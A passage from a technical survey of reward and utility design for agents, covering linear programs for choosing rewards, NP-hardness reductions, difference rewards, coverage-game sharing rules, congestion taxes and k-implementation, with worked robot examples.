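Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first computes how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies times the rewards, so it is linear in the rewards. The algorithm then solves a linear program that maximises ε, subject to all acceptable policies having the same value and all others being worth at least ε less. A suitable reward exists if the maximum is positive.

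The number of policies is exponential in the number of states, but the program needs to include only the neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With 100 states and five actions, each acceptable policy has at most 400 neighbours, out of about 8 × 10⁶⁹ policies in all. This is enough because an agent can reach an optimal policy from any other by a series of improvements that each change one state's action. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, the path to it from an acceptable policy would include a step to a neighbour. That step can't be an improvement, because the neighbours are all worse than the acceptable policies, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. The path from any unacceptable policy to the optimal one also passes through a neighbour, so the unacceptable policy is no better than that neighbour and is worse than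 the acceptable ones.

The running time is polynomial in the length of the list of acceptable policies. If the designer describes these policies indirectly, for example as all policies that avoid certain actions, the list may be exponentially long.

The method also needs rewards that can take any value. If every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a reward satisfies a list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard. Abel and colleagues prove this by a reduction from a version of 3-SAT. The agent makes one decision, which leads at random to one of several end states, and the designer sets the rewards of the end states. Each variable has two end states, one for "true" and one for "false", and two comparisons ensure that exactly one of them has reward 1. Each clause becomes an action that leads to the end states of its three literals with equal probability, and this action must be worth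 more than 0. A suitable reward therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. With fractional rewards, the designer could set every literal's end state to 1/2, which would satisfy all the comparisons even if the formula had no solution.

### A limited budget for bonuses

If the agent already has its own reward, the designer may only be able to add bonuses. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer whose reward differs from the agent's and who can offer bonuses that sum to at most B over all states and actions. The agent then maximises its own reward plus the bonuses. Choosing the best bonuses for the designer is NP-hard under this limit, but without it the designer could pick its favourite policy and offer just enough for the agent to follow it.

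The reduction is from the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items whose total weight is within a limit. Suppose chance gives a robot one of three jobs, which it can do or skip:

| Job | Cost to the robot | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 11 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 6 |

The robot does a job only if the bonus covers the job's cost. Job A has the best ratio of value to cost, but funding it from a budget of 7 leaves too little for B or C and yields 11/3 on average. Funding B and C instead yields 14/3. With many jobs and large numbers, finding the best set to fund is the general knapsack problem.

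Ben-Porat and colleagues give an approximation algorithm for processes shaped like a tree, where each state has only one predecessor. It relies on the fact that the cheapest bonuses for a policy leave the agent exactly as well off as it was without them. In the battery example, the bonus of 2.22 brings the value of recharging up to 6.67, which is what the robot could already get by delivering. The bonus needed at one state therefore does not depend on the bonuses further down the tree. The algorithm works upwards from the leaves and computes, for each state and each rounded budget, the best way to divide the money among the branches. If the designer can spend B(1 + α), the result is at least as good as the best possible with B. The time is proportional to

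|A||S|k(|S|/α)³,

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and k the largest number of branches. For 100 states, two actions, two branches and α = 0.1, this is 4 × 10¹¹.

When transitions are deterministic, each policy is a path, and the designer can induce any path on which the agent's own total reward is within the budget B of its best. In an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the agent's favourite path gives the agent 8 and the designer 2, a second path gives them 7 and 3.5, and a third gives them 6 and 5. A budget of 1 is enough to induce the second path and a budget of 2 is enough for the third, but a budget of 0.99 leaves the agent on its favourite path. These jumps can mislead methods that improve a reward by small adjustments.

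This version is also NP-hard, because it includes as a special case the problem of finding the shortest route whose total weight is within a limit. The approximation algorithm rounds all rewards to multiples of ε and works backwards from the end. At each state it keeps the possible pairs of total rewards for the agent and the designer, and discards any pair that is no better than another for either of them. With H steps and rewards of at most 1, it needs an extra budget of at most Hε and loses at most Hε of the designer's reward. For ten steps and ε = 0.01, both bounds are 0.1, and each state keeps at most 1,001 pairs.

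### Any policy that avoids forbidden actions

Rounding does not help in the problem that Banihashem and colleagues study. Their designer has a list of forbidden actions and wants the smallest change to the reward that makes every nearly optimal policy avoid them. Letting the agent adopt any allowed policy makes the problem harder, because the designer has to find, among exponentially many policies, the one that takes the smallest change to induce.

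The reduction is from exact cover, the problem of deciding whether a collection of three-element sets includes k sets that together contain each of 3k elements exactly once. The process has a state for each element and a state for each set. At an element's state, the agent can take a forbidden shortcut or go to any set that contains the element. Initially, no set's reward is quite high enough to rule out the shortcut. Raising a set's reward by 1 rules it out for all three of the set's elements. If an exact cover exists, the designer can therefore rule out every shortcut by raising k rewards by 1, a change of √k in Euclidean norm.

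Raising the sets' rewards by more than k in total makes a forbidden action too attractive in another state, where that action leads to a randomly chosen set. The designer could instead change the rewards at the elements' states, but the construction includes so many copies of these states that doing so would greatly increase the objective value. So if there is no exact cover, every solution has an objective value far above √k.

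Even approximating the minimum cost within a factor of (|S||A|)^((1−p)/2) is NP-hard, for any fixed p between 0 and 1. As p approaches 0, this factor approaches the square root of the number of state-action pairs, which is about 32 for a thousand pairs. The problem is easy if actions do not affect transitions, because the designer can treat each state separately.

For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues propose a local search. It starts with the allowed policy that scores best on the original reward and estimates the cost of inducing it. It then forbids one of that policy's actions, finds the best remaining policy, and keeps the new policy if it lowers the objective, which is cost minus score. The result is never worse than the starting policy. In three small grid worlds, the search lowered the objective from 14.96 to 3.82 in one and from 9.46 to 7.92 in another, and changed nothing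 in the third. Both improvements came from sending the agent to a different goal, which was less rewarding but had a lower cost to induce.

### Agents that have to learn

These algorithms assume that the agent finds an optimal policy. A learning agent may not, so a practical reward must also guide it toward one. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) looks for rewards that preserve the optimal policies, give the agent useful feedback and are non-zero in few places. *MLREF* (2026) uses language models to design rewards, and looks for the reward whose trained policy scores best on a separate measure of performance. Testing a candidate reward this way requires training an agent, and there is generally no list of linear constraints to solve.

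A reward computed from the desired policies can still help with learning. Abel and colleagues tested one by training an agent with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, in a small grid world with a goal and a fire. The agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and ended with slightly different behaviour.

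### Whether any agent could succeed

A designer may know only the result the agent should achieve. Michael Wooldridge's agent design problem, from 2000, is to decide whether some agent is guaranteed to succeed at a task in a given environment. The task is either to reach one of a set of goal states or to avoid a set of bad ones. Unlike in a Markov decision process, the environment's response can depend on everything that has happened so far.

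No reward will help if no agent can succeed at the task. Whether one can is undecidable when there is no limit on the number of actions. If the number of steps is polynomially bounded, the problem is PSPACE-complete in general. An algorithm can explore the tree of possible actions and responses one branch at a time, which takes little memory but may take exponential time. *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* (Stewart, 2003) classifies the bounded problems by the numbers of environment states and agent actions. Apart from trivial cases, each is complete for P, NP, coNP or PSPACE. The general bounded problem is easier if the agent can react only to the current state, but it is still intractable under standard assumptions.

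### Not knowing what to ask for

All the problems so far include a correct description of what the designer wants. But designers make mistakes, so *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward they write as evidence about the reward they have in mind. The robot assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer was thinking of. It then infers which true rewards would make that reward a sensible choice.

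Suppose a designer writes a reward for a warehouse with dry floors and doesn't mention water. The robot then moves to a warehouse where a shortcut crosses a wet patch. The true reward might penalise crossing wet floors by 10 or not at all. Both possibilities explain the written reward equally well, since they give the same rewards in the first warehouse. If the robot considered them equally likely beforehand, it still does, so it expects a penalty of 5 for crossing and should take the longer route if the shortcut saves only 2.

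This inference takes a lot of computation. To judge how strongly a written reward supports a possible true one, the robot must compare it with all the other rewards the designer might have written. With twelve features and four possible weights for each, there are nearly 17 million possible rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) calls the exact calculation intractable unless the set of possible written rewards is small and finite, and uses random sampling instead. It also lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines these rewards as independent evidence about the true one.

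A designer who knows exactly which behaviour they want may still need to write a separate reward for each environment. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which the same actions have opposite effects. A reward that depends only on the state can produce the wanted policy in either environment, but no single reward of this kind works in both. If the designer can list the environments, they can use a linear program to look for one reward that works in all of them. But if a robot's reward was written for a warehouse without wet floors, faster computation would not tell the robot whether the designer minds them. The robot would need new evidence, such as a reward written for a warehouse with wet floors.

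## Assigning objectives to many agents

A designer who owns all the agents can give each of them any objective. With complete information and enough computing power, the designer could work out the best action for every agent and tell it what to do. But agents such as robots often have to decide from what they can see nearby, and the sites, routes and number of robots may change after the designer has written the software. The designer therefore looks for objectives under which selfish choices lead to high welfare in every situation that might arise. Researchers call this utility design.

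In the standard model, each agent chooses one or more resources, such as sites to inspect, from its own list of options. A local utility rule is a function f that determines the agents' rewards. If j agents choose a site worth v, each gets a reward of v·f(j) from it, and an agent that chooses several sites gets the sum of its rewards. Each agent needs to know only the values of the sites it could choose and how many agents are at each.

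Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that such a game always has a pure equilibrium. The potential of a joint action is the sum of v·(f(1) + … + f(j)) over the sites. When one agent moves, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward, so no agent can gain by moving from the joint action with the highest potential.

The same rule has to work in many different games, so its price of anarchy is the lowest ratio of pure-equilibrium welfare to best possible welfare in any of them.

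### Two robots and three sites

Sites A and B are each worth 1, and site C is worth 0. Robot 1 may take A or B, and robot 2 may take A or C. Welfare is the total value of the sites that have at least one robot. The best assignment sends robot 1 to B and robot 2 to A, for a welfare of 2.

A natural reward for a robot is its marginal contribution, the welfare with the robot minus the welfare without it. A robot alone at a site then gets the site's full value, and robots that share a site get nothing. Suppose robot 1 takes A and robot 2 takes C. Robot 1 gets 1 and would also get 1 at B. Robot 2 gets 0 and would also get 0 at A, because robot 1 already covers it. Neither robot gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, with a welfare of 1, half of the optimum.

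Now suppose two robots at the same site each get half its value. Robot 2 can get 1/2 at A, so it leaves C. Robot 1 now gets only 1/2 at A, so it moves to B. The robots end up at the best assignment, which is the only equilibrium. Robot 2's move adds nothing to welfare by itself, but it gives robot 1 a reason to move to B.

Half shares can also attract too many robots to one site. If both robots can choose between a site worth 3 and a site worth 1, each prefers half of 3 to all of 1, so both go to the larger site and welfare is 3 instead of 4. If each robot's objective were its marginal contribution, one of them would choose the smaller site.

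### Difference rewards

In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA's Ames Research Center began a research programme, which they called collective intelligence, on which private objectives would lead a group of learning agents to a high value of a global objective. One of their answers was to give each agent its marginal contribution as its objective. This is the value of the global objective minus the value it would have had if the agent had been absent or had taken some default action. They called it the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Later researchers call it a difference reward.

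The subtracted term does not depend on what the agent does, so a difference reward gives the agent the same incentives as the full global objective, but it is easier to learn from. Suppose fifty robots' hourly deliveries vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 2. The fleet's total then has a standard deviation of about 14. To detect that a better choice adds one delivery an hour, a robot rewarded for the total needs about fifty times as many trials as one rewarded for its own contribution.

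The designer must estimate what would have happened without each agent. In the coverage problem, this requires only a count of the robots at each site, but in general it requires a model of the whole system. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues used a neural network for this in a method called COMA. The network estimates the value of a joint action, and COMA subtracts the average value over the other actions the agent might have taken. In small StarCraft battles, COMA performed better than the other actor-critic methods they tested.

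Better learning does not remove bad equilibria, though. Under difference rewards, a joint action is an equilibrium if no agent can raise welfare by changing only its own action. The robots at A and C are stuck because both must move to improve welfare. Some smooth global objectives have no such suboptimal equilibria. In *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, Grassi (2026) proposes paying each agent according to the gradient of a known system loss, and proves that if the total loss, including the agents' private costs, is strictly convex and differentiable, the only equilibrium is the global optimum. The robots' problem does not meet these conditions because they choose among separate sites.

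A designer who has no suitable formula for the rewards can search for them by simulation. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019) train simulated agents under one set of reward changes, measure the outcome and use Bayesian optimisation to choose the next set. They apply the method to a system of 2,000 self-interested agents.

### Better ways to share

Marginal contribution and equal sharing both guarantee at least half of the best possible welfare in coverage problems. Any other rule gives the same guarantee if it pays a lone agent a site's full value, never gives a negative reward and never hands out more in total than the site is worth.

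To see why, take an equilibrium with welfare W. The agents' rewards add up to at most W. If an agent switched to its part in the best assignment, it would get the full value of any site there that nobody covers now. Since no agent gains by switching, these uncovered sites are worth at most W in total. The other sites in the best assignment are already covered, so they are also worth at most W in total. The best possible welfare is therefore at most 2W.

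No local rule can guarantee the best assignment. Suppose three sites in a row are each worth 1. Robot 1 must take the first site, robot 2 can take the first or second, and robot 3 can take the second or third. If robot 2 joins robot 1 and robot 3 takes the second site, robot 2 shares its site with one other robot and would also share the second site with one. Robot 3 is alone and would also be alone at the third site. Neither gains by moving under any local rule, so the robots can remain at two sites when they could cover three.

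Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, extends this row to a branching tree in which every agent faces the same kind of tie. If up to three agents can share a site, the equilibrium covers 7 of 11 sites, or 63.6%. As the limit on sharing rises, the fraction falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%. Gairing also gives a rule that guarantees this fraction for any number of agents:

f(j) = (j − 1)! · (e − 1/0! − 1/1! − … − 1/(j − 1)!) / (e − 1).

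| Agents at the site | Marginal contribution | Equal share | Gairing's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.180 |
| **Guaranteed fraction of best welfare** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.632 |

The guarantee depends on j·f(j) − f(j + 1), the total reward of j agents at a site minus the reward one more agent would get by joining them. When this difference is large, agents at the site lose a lot by leaving and outsiders have little reason to join, so bad equilibria can persist. If its largest value over all j is χ, the rule guarantees at least 1/(1 + χ) of the best welfare. Marginal contribution has χ = 1, and under equal sharing the difference approaches 1 as j grows. Gairing's rule keeps it at 1/(e − 1), or about 0.582, for every j.

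Unless P = NP, no centralised polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a 1 − 1/e fraction of the optimum for the coverage problem either, even when all agents have the same options. A well-chosen local rule therefore matches the worst-case guarantee of the best polynomial-time algorithm that controls every agent.

This comparison assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium. Gairing proved that finding one is PLS-complete when site values can be large. PLS is a class of local-search problems in which each step improves the solution, but the search may take exponentially many steps.

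### Finding the best rule with a linear program

In other problems, extra agents at a site still add value. If each of j drones finds a target with probability p, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^j. In general, let a site used by j agents produce v·w(j). *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) shows how to compute the best rule f for any such function w.

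They begin with the worst game for a given rule. There are infinitely many games, but each agent needs only two options, its choice in the bad equilibrium and its choice in the best assignment. Three counts then describe each site: a agents use it only in the equilibrium, b use it only in the best assignment, and x use it in both. Per unit of its value v, the site adds w(a + x) to welfare in the equilibrium and w(b + x) in the best assignment. If each agent considers switching to its best-assignment choice on its own, the site's contribution to their combined loss is

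a·f(a + x) − b·f(a + x + 1).

At an equilibrium, the combined loss over all sites cannot be negative. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that this single condition can replace the separate conditions for each agent without changing the worst ratio. The only remaining unknowns are the total values of the sites with each combination of counts, and the problem is linear in them.

The dual of this linear program has a constraint for each combination of counts, and f also appears linearly in it. The designer can therefore choose f at the same time, by minimising μ subject to f(1) ≥ 1 and

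w(b + x) − μ·w(a + x) + a·f(a + x) − b·f(a + x + 1) ≤ 0.

The best price of anarchy is 1/μ. For fifty robots, the program has 51 unknowns and needs only 5,001 of these constraints. For coverage with two agents and f(1) = 1, the constraints that matter are μ ≥ 2 − f(2) and μ ≥ 1 + f(2). The solution is f(2) = 1/2 and μ = 3/2, so the best rule gives each agent half the value of a resource they both cover, and it guarantees 2/3 of the best welfare.

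In a companion paper with the same title, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) tested the rules on 100,000 random problems with ten vehicles and eleven targets. Each vehicle could choose between two targets and had an 80% chance of success. They found the worst equilibrium of every problem by exhaustive search.

| Rule | Guaranteed fraction | Lowest fraction in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
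| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Linear program | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The random problems were much kinder than the worst case, but the ranking of the rules was the same.

### What the better guarantee costs

Under marginal contribution, an agent can gain only by raising welfare, so the best assignment is always an equilibrium. Half shares lack this property, as the example with sites worth 3 and 1 showed. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) proves that local rules face a tradeoff between the welfare of the worst equilibrium and that of the best. For any rule that guarantees 1 − 1/e of the optimal welfare in every equilibrium, there are games in which even the best equilibrium achieves no more than that. Any rule that always keeps the best assignment as an equilibrium guarantees at most 1/2 of the optimal welfare. A designer who can steer the agents to a good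 equilibrium may therefore prefer marginal contribution. The tradeoff disappears if the agents also learn one fact about the whole system, roughly the value of the most valuable uncovered site.

The better guarantee also requires agents to observe one another. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) extends the linear program to agents that observe only some of the others. In coverage problems, no rule guarantees more than 1/2 if even one agent cannot observe one of the others. Marginal contribution achieves 1/2 in many of these networks, including all those where at least one agent in every pair can observe the other. These results cover only games that have a pure equilibrium, which some games lack when visibility is limited.

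Local rules guarantee very little when agents depend on one another's help. Suppose j robots at a site produce j² units of value. Ten robots could produce 100 together at a shared site, but each also has its own site, where it can produce 1. If they all start at their own sites, a robot that moves to the shared site is alone there and gets the same reward as before, whatever the rule. The robots can therefore stay where they are, with a total welfare of 10. Paccagnan and Marden show that for n agents and returns that grow in this way, the best possible guarantee is a fraction n/w(n) of the maximum welfare, where w(n) is the value n agents produce at one site. Equal sharing achieves this guarantee, which is 10% in the example.

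### Taxes in congestion games

In a congestion game, the designer wants to keep total cost low, so the price of anarchy is the highest ratio of equilibrium cost to the lowest possible cost. It is always at least 1. Suppose three robots share six aisles, and the delay in each aisle equals the number of robots in it.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | G1, H1 | G2, H2, H3 |
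| **Robot 2** | G2, H2 | G3, H3, H1 |
| **Robot 3** | G3, H3 | G1, H1, H2 |

If all the robots take their short routes, each has a delay of 2 and the total is 6. If all take their long routes, every G aisle has one robot and every H aisle has two, so each robot has a delay of 5. A robot that switched to its short route would share the G aisle with one other robot and the H aisle with two, for a delay of 2 + 3 = 5. No robot gains by switching, so the long routes are an equilibrium, with a total delay of 15, or 2.5 times the minimum. This is the worst possible ratio when delays are affine, meaning a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the number of users.

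The designer can add a tax to each robot's delay. If the designer owns the robots, the tax is another term in their objective and no money changes hands. The counterpart of marginal contribution is to charge each robot for the delay it causes to others. The cost to a robot, meaning delay plus tax, in an aisle with j robots is then 2j − 1 instead of j. In the example, this makes the bad equilibrium more stable, because a robot's cost is 7 on the long route and 8 if it switches. A flat tax of 0.1 per aisle works better. A robot's cost is then 5.3 on the long route and 5.2 if it switches, so the robots leave the long route.

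*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) computes the best local taxes, which depend only on each resource's own delay function. The table compares worst-case ratios for affine delays and for delays that grow at most quadratically with the number of users.

| Tax | Affine | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 |
| Delay caused to others | 3.00 | 13.00 |
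| Best flat local tax | 2.15 | 5.33 |
| Best local tax that depends on the number of users | 2.012 | 5.101 |
| Best tax that uses information about the whole system | 2 | 5 |

Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, prove that the last row is also the limit for any polynomial-time algorithm, even one that controls every agent, unless P = NP. For a delay function ℓ, the limit is the largest value over whole numbers x of

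E[P·ℓ(P)] / (x·ℓ(x)),

where P is a Poisson random number with mean x. The denominator is the cost of a resource that exactly x agents use, and the numerator is its expected cost if the number of users varies at random around x. In the hard instances, no fast algorithm can tell whether the agents could coordinate on the even arrangement. For ℓ(x) = x the ratio is 1 + 1/x, which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2.

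To set the taxes, the designer solves a relaxed problem in which agents may split themselves between their options and each resource's cost is the Poisson average. This problem is convex, so it can be solved efficiently, and its solution determines the tax on each resource. The resulting guarantee can be as close to the limit as the designer likes, and it also holds for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. The designer can therefore use Jiang and Leyton-Brown's method to compute a correlated equilibrium of the taxed game, then pick the lowest-cost joint action from the equilibrium's short list. This gives a polynomial-time algorithm with the best possible worst-case ratio.

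### A barrier for every design

Roughgarden, in *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria*, explains why the guarantees for coverage rules and taxes stop where those of fast algorithms stop. The argument has four premises:

- A polynomial-time algorithm turns each instance of the welfare problem into a game, and some joint action in that game achieves the best welfare.
- Every such game has an equilibrium.
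- A computer can check in polynomial time whether given strategies are an equilibrium, and compute their welfare.
- Approximating the best welfare within some factor is NP-hard.

When the sites in a coverage problem are worth 100 in total, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems where the agents can cover every site from problems where they can cover sites worth at most 64. If some design guaranteed 70% of the best welfare in every equilibrium, an equilibrium with a welfare of at most 64 would prove that the agents cannot cover every site, because otherwise its welfare would be at least 70. Every problem of the second kind would have such a proof, and a computer could check it quickly. This would contradict the assumption that NP ≠ coNP.

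The equilibrium has to be easy to check, but it need not be easy to find. If it is easier to find, a weaker assumption gives the same conclusion. For approximate Nash equilibria, it is enough to assume that PPAD does not contain NP. For correlated equilibria, which a polynomial-time algorithm can find in these games, P ≠ NP is enough. All of these assumptions are unproved, and proving any of them would prove P ≠ NP. For some auctions, Roughgarden instead uses limits on communication to get results that need no unproved assumption.

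The barrier covers objectives, taxes and any other way of designing the game, but it depends on all four premises. When several items are sold at once through separate first-price auctions, every pure equilibrium is efficient, even though the welfare problem can be very hard. This does not contradict the barrier, because many of these auctions have no pure equilibrium. The barrier also does not apply to games whose welfare problem is easy, such as the two-by-two game of cooperation and safety, where a better design may remove the inefficiency entirely. A designer with enough time to compute the best assignment in advance can reward each agent for doing its part.

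The problem remains even if the rule has good equilibria as well as bad ones. The marginal contribution rule always makes the best assignment an equilibrium, but a fast general method for leading agents to that equilibrium would also solve the welfare problem.

The barrier is a worst-case limit and can be much weaker for the problems a designer has in practice. When delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, the general limit is 52 times the lowest total delay. But in standard road data, most of the travel time on a road does not depend on traffic, and Paccagnan and Gairing find that this factor is then close to 1. For affine delays with a fixed part of 9 and an extra 1 per robot, the factor is 1.1, so suitable taxes can keep the total delay within about 10% of the minimum in every equilibrium.

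## Changing agents' rewards on a limited budget

Only a designer who owns the agents can choose their objectives freely. The leased robots in the warehouse keep the objectives their firms gave them, and the operator can only add payments or charges on top. The designer must then find the cheapest additions that produce an acceptable outcome.

### A promise that costs nothing

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced a version of this problem, called k-implementation, in 2004. The designer promises each agent non-negative payments that depend on the joint action. The designer assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies, those for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better, whatever the other agents do. The promises are a k-implementation of a set of desired outcomes if every outcome that can still occur under this assumption is in the set and costs the designer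 at most k.

In the game of cooperation and safety, the operator can promise 4 to any agent that cooperates while the other plays safe. The payoffs become:

| | Cooperate | Play safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |
| **Play safe** | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

Cooperating now yields 4 and playing safe yields 3, whatever the other agent does. Both agents therefore cooperate, and the operator never has to pay. The promise works only if the agents believe it, so they must be able to see that the operator has the 4 to spend.

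The same trick works for any pure Nash equilibrium. The designer does not have to pay what it promised for outcomes that never happen, so it pays only what the agents could gain by deviating from the target. To get the row agent to cooperate and the column agent to play safe, the operator would have to pay them 3 and 1 respectively, which is what each could gain by switching.

### Finding the cheapest promises

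The problem becomes hard when the designer would accept any of several outcomes. The designer must then choose which strategies to leave in play, and that choice determines which promises are free. Monderer and Tennenholtz's proof that the problem is NP-hard was wrong, because the games it built from formulas with no solution also allowed cheap promises. *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) gave a correct proof.

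Their first construction turns a 3-SAT formula into a game with six agents:

- Agents 5 and 6 chase each other through the list of variables, with payoffs that make it expensive to rule out any variable.
- Agent 1 gets 1 for naming either literal of the variable that agent 6 chose. A tiny promise is enough to make it drop one of the two literals, but making it drop both would cost 1.
- Agents 2 and 3 get 1 for naming the same literal as agent 1, or 0.1 for abstaining. The designer can cheaply make them drop only the literals that agent 1 has dropped.
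- Agent 4 gets 1 for naming a clause when agents 1, 2 and 3 name its three literals in order, or 0.1 for abstaining. The designer wants it always to abstain.

If all three literals of a clause remain in play, the other agents might name them, and the designer would then owe agent 4 at least 0.9 for abstaining. If at least one literal has been dropped, the agents cannot name all three, and the promise to agent 4 costs nothing. If dropped literals count as true, the designer can avoid paying agent 4 exactly when the formula has a solution. The minimum cost is therefore either almost zero or at least 0.9, so even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard. A second construction shows that the problem is NP-complete for two agents if a mixture of strategies can also dominate a strategy.

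Deng, Tang and Zheng also give an algorithm for a variant that limits the largest payment to any one agent. With n agents, its solution costs at most n times the minimum total. The algorithm is a mixed-integer program that uses yes/no variables for which strategies are kept and linear constraints that require these strategies to dominate the rest. On random two-agent games, it took 0.09 seconds with ten strategies per agent and 216 seconds with seventy. Exhaustive search for the original problem took 580 seconds with only nine strategies per agent. On 500 random games with ten strategies each, the program's average cost was within 1% of that of exhaustive search.

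The variant takes polynomial time in supermodular games, where an agent gains more from raising its action when the others raise theirs. If each agent's desired actions form an interval, the algorithm only needs to consider intervals of surviving actions. Ten ordered actions have 55 intervals, compared with 1,023 non-empty subsets.

### Subsidies in games that never end

A warehouse runs indefinitely, so the designer may care about what keeps happening. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which agents move simultaneously from state to state for ever. Each agent maximises its mean payoff, the long-run average of what it earns per step. The designer adds whole-number subsidies for particular agents in particular states. The budget limits the sum of these subsidies, counting each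 one once, however often the agent collects it.

The designer states its goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A more restricted language, GR(1), allows only goals of the form "if these things keep happening, then those things keep happening". One such goal is that if parcels keep arriving at both docks, then robots keep visiting both.

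In an example from Gutierrez and colleagues, two robots shuttle between opposite corners of a grid that is three cells wide and two cells high. Each trip takes two moves and passes through one of the two middle cells. Each move subtracts 1 from a robot's reward and each delivery adds 3, so a robot averages 1/2 per step by either route. In some equilibria the robots use different middle cells, and in others they repeatedly meet in the same one. Suppose the designer assigns each robot a different middle cell and adds a bonus of 1 for each delivery through it. Each robot then averages 1 per step on its assigned route, and the robots stay apart in every equilibrium.

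Rational verification is the problem of checking which temporal properties hold in a game's equilibria when its rewards are left unchanged. Equilibrium design is the problem of deciding whether some subsidy scheme within the budget can make a property hold in at least one equilibrium, or in all of them. The version for all equilibria also requires that an equilibrium exists, since otherwise a scheme could succeed by eliminating every equilibrium.

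| Designer's goal | Some equilibrium meets it | Every equilibrium meets it |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | NP-complete | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains the problems of deciding whether there is an x such that every y passes a quick check. These classifications stay the same if the designer also requires total welfare, or the worst-off agent's payoff, to reach a threshold.

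### Why "every" can be harder than "some"

The algorithms rely on punishment. Suppose the agents agree to follow a path through the states, and all the others punish any agent who leaves it. The path is an equilibrium exactly when each agent's average reward along it is at least the most the agent could secure after any deviation. This maximum, called the punishment value, is found by solving a zero-sum game between that agent and all the others.

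For the "some" version, the algorithm guesses a subsidy scheme and the punishments, removes the moves that would make a deviation profitable, and looks for a path that meets the designer's goal. With a GR(1) goal, a linear program can find this path. Its variables represent how often the path uses each transition. Its constraints ensure that the path leaves each state as often as it enters it, gives every agent at least its punishment value, and keeps visiting the required states. The scheme, the punishments and the linear program's solution form a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

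In the "every" version, the designer needs a scheme with no bad equilibria, so finding one good path is not enough. A single bad equilibrium is a short proof that a scheme fails, but there may be no short proof that a scheme has none. The question is therefore whether there is a scheme for which every equilibrium is good, and this "there is, for every" pattern is characteristic of the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even with two robots, twenty states and a budget of 10, there are about ten billion schemes, and each may have a huge number of equilibria.

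With LTL goals the difference disappears, because polynomial memory is enough to try every scheme and look for counterexamples to each. The problem is PSPACE-hard even with one agent, no budget and payoffs of zero, since it then amounts to checking whether some path satisfies the formula. The "some" version with GR(1) goals is NP-hard even with no budget and a goal that always holds, because deciding whether these games have an equilibrium is NP-hard. In these cases, choosing subsidies does not raise the problem's complexity class above that of checking the original game.

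### Goals that no tax can outweigh

The promise of 4 changed the agents' behaviour because it was worth more to them than playing safe. In *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*, Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013) study agents that no amount of money can persuade to give up their goals. In a Boolean game, each agent controls some yes/no variables and has a logical formula as its goal. The agent considers costs and taxes only when choosing between actions that serve that goal equally well.

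Suppose robot 1 needs gate A open, while robot 2 controls gates A and B and needs at least one of them open. Opening A costs 10 and opening B is free, so robot 2 opens only B and robot 1 can't achieve its goal. If the designer puts a tax of 11 on opening B, robot 2 opens A instead, and both robots achieve their goals without paying any tax. But no tax would make robot 2 leave both gates shut.

Taxes also cannot always remove a bad equilibrium. If two robots only need to be on the same radio channel and the designer wants them on channel 1, they can stay on channel 2 whatever the tax, because a robot that switched alone would lose contact. In general, taxes can only select among the equilibria that the game would have if all actions were free. Taxes can achieve an objective in some equilibrium exactly when one of those equilibria satisfies it. The taxes can then be small, since they only have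 to cancel out differences in cost and add a slight penalty for deviating.

Deciding whether at least one such equilibrium exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even checking that a given outcome is an equilibrium is coNP-complete, since the number of choices an agent has grows exponentially with its variables, and thirty variables already give over a billion. When every goal is in disjunctive normal form (a list of alternative ways to succeed), that check takes polynomial time and the design problem is NP-complete.

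Wooldridge and colleagues place the "every" version in the same class, but their short proof appears to leave out a step. Showing that a bad outcome is not an equilibrium means finding an agent with a profitable deviation, which is itself a search through exponentially many choices. As written, the argument seems to show only that the problem is in the third level.

### Rewards that depend on what has happened

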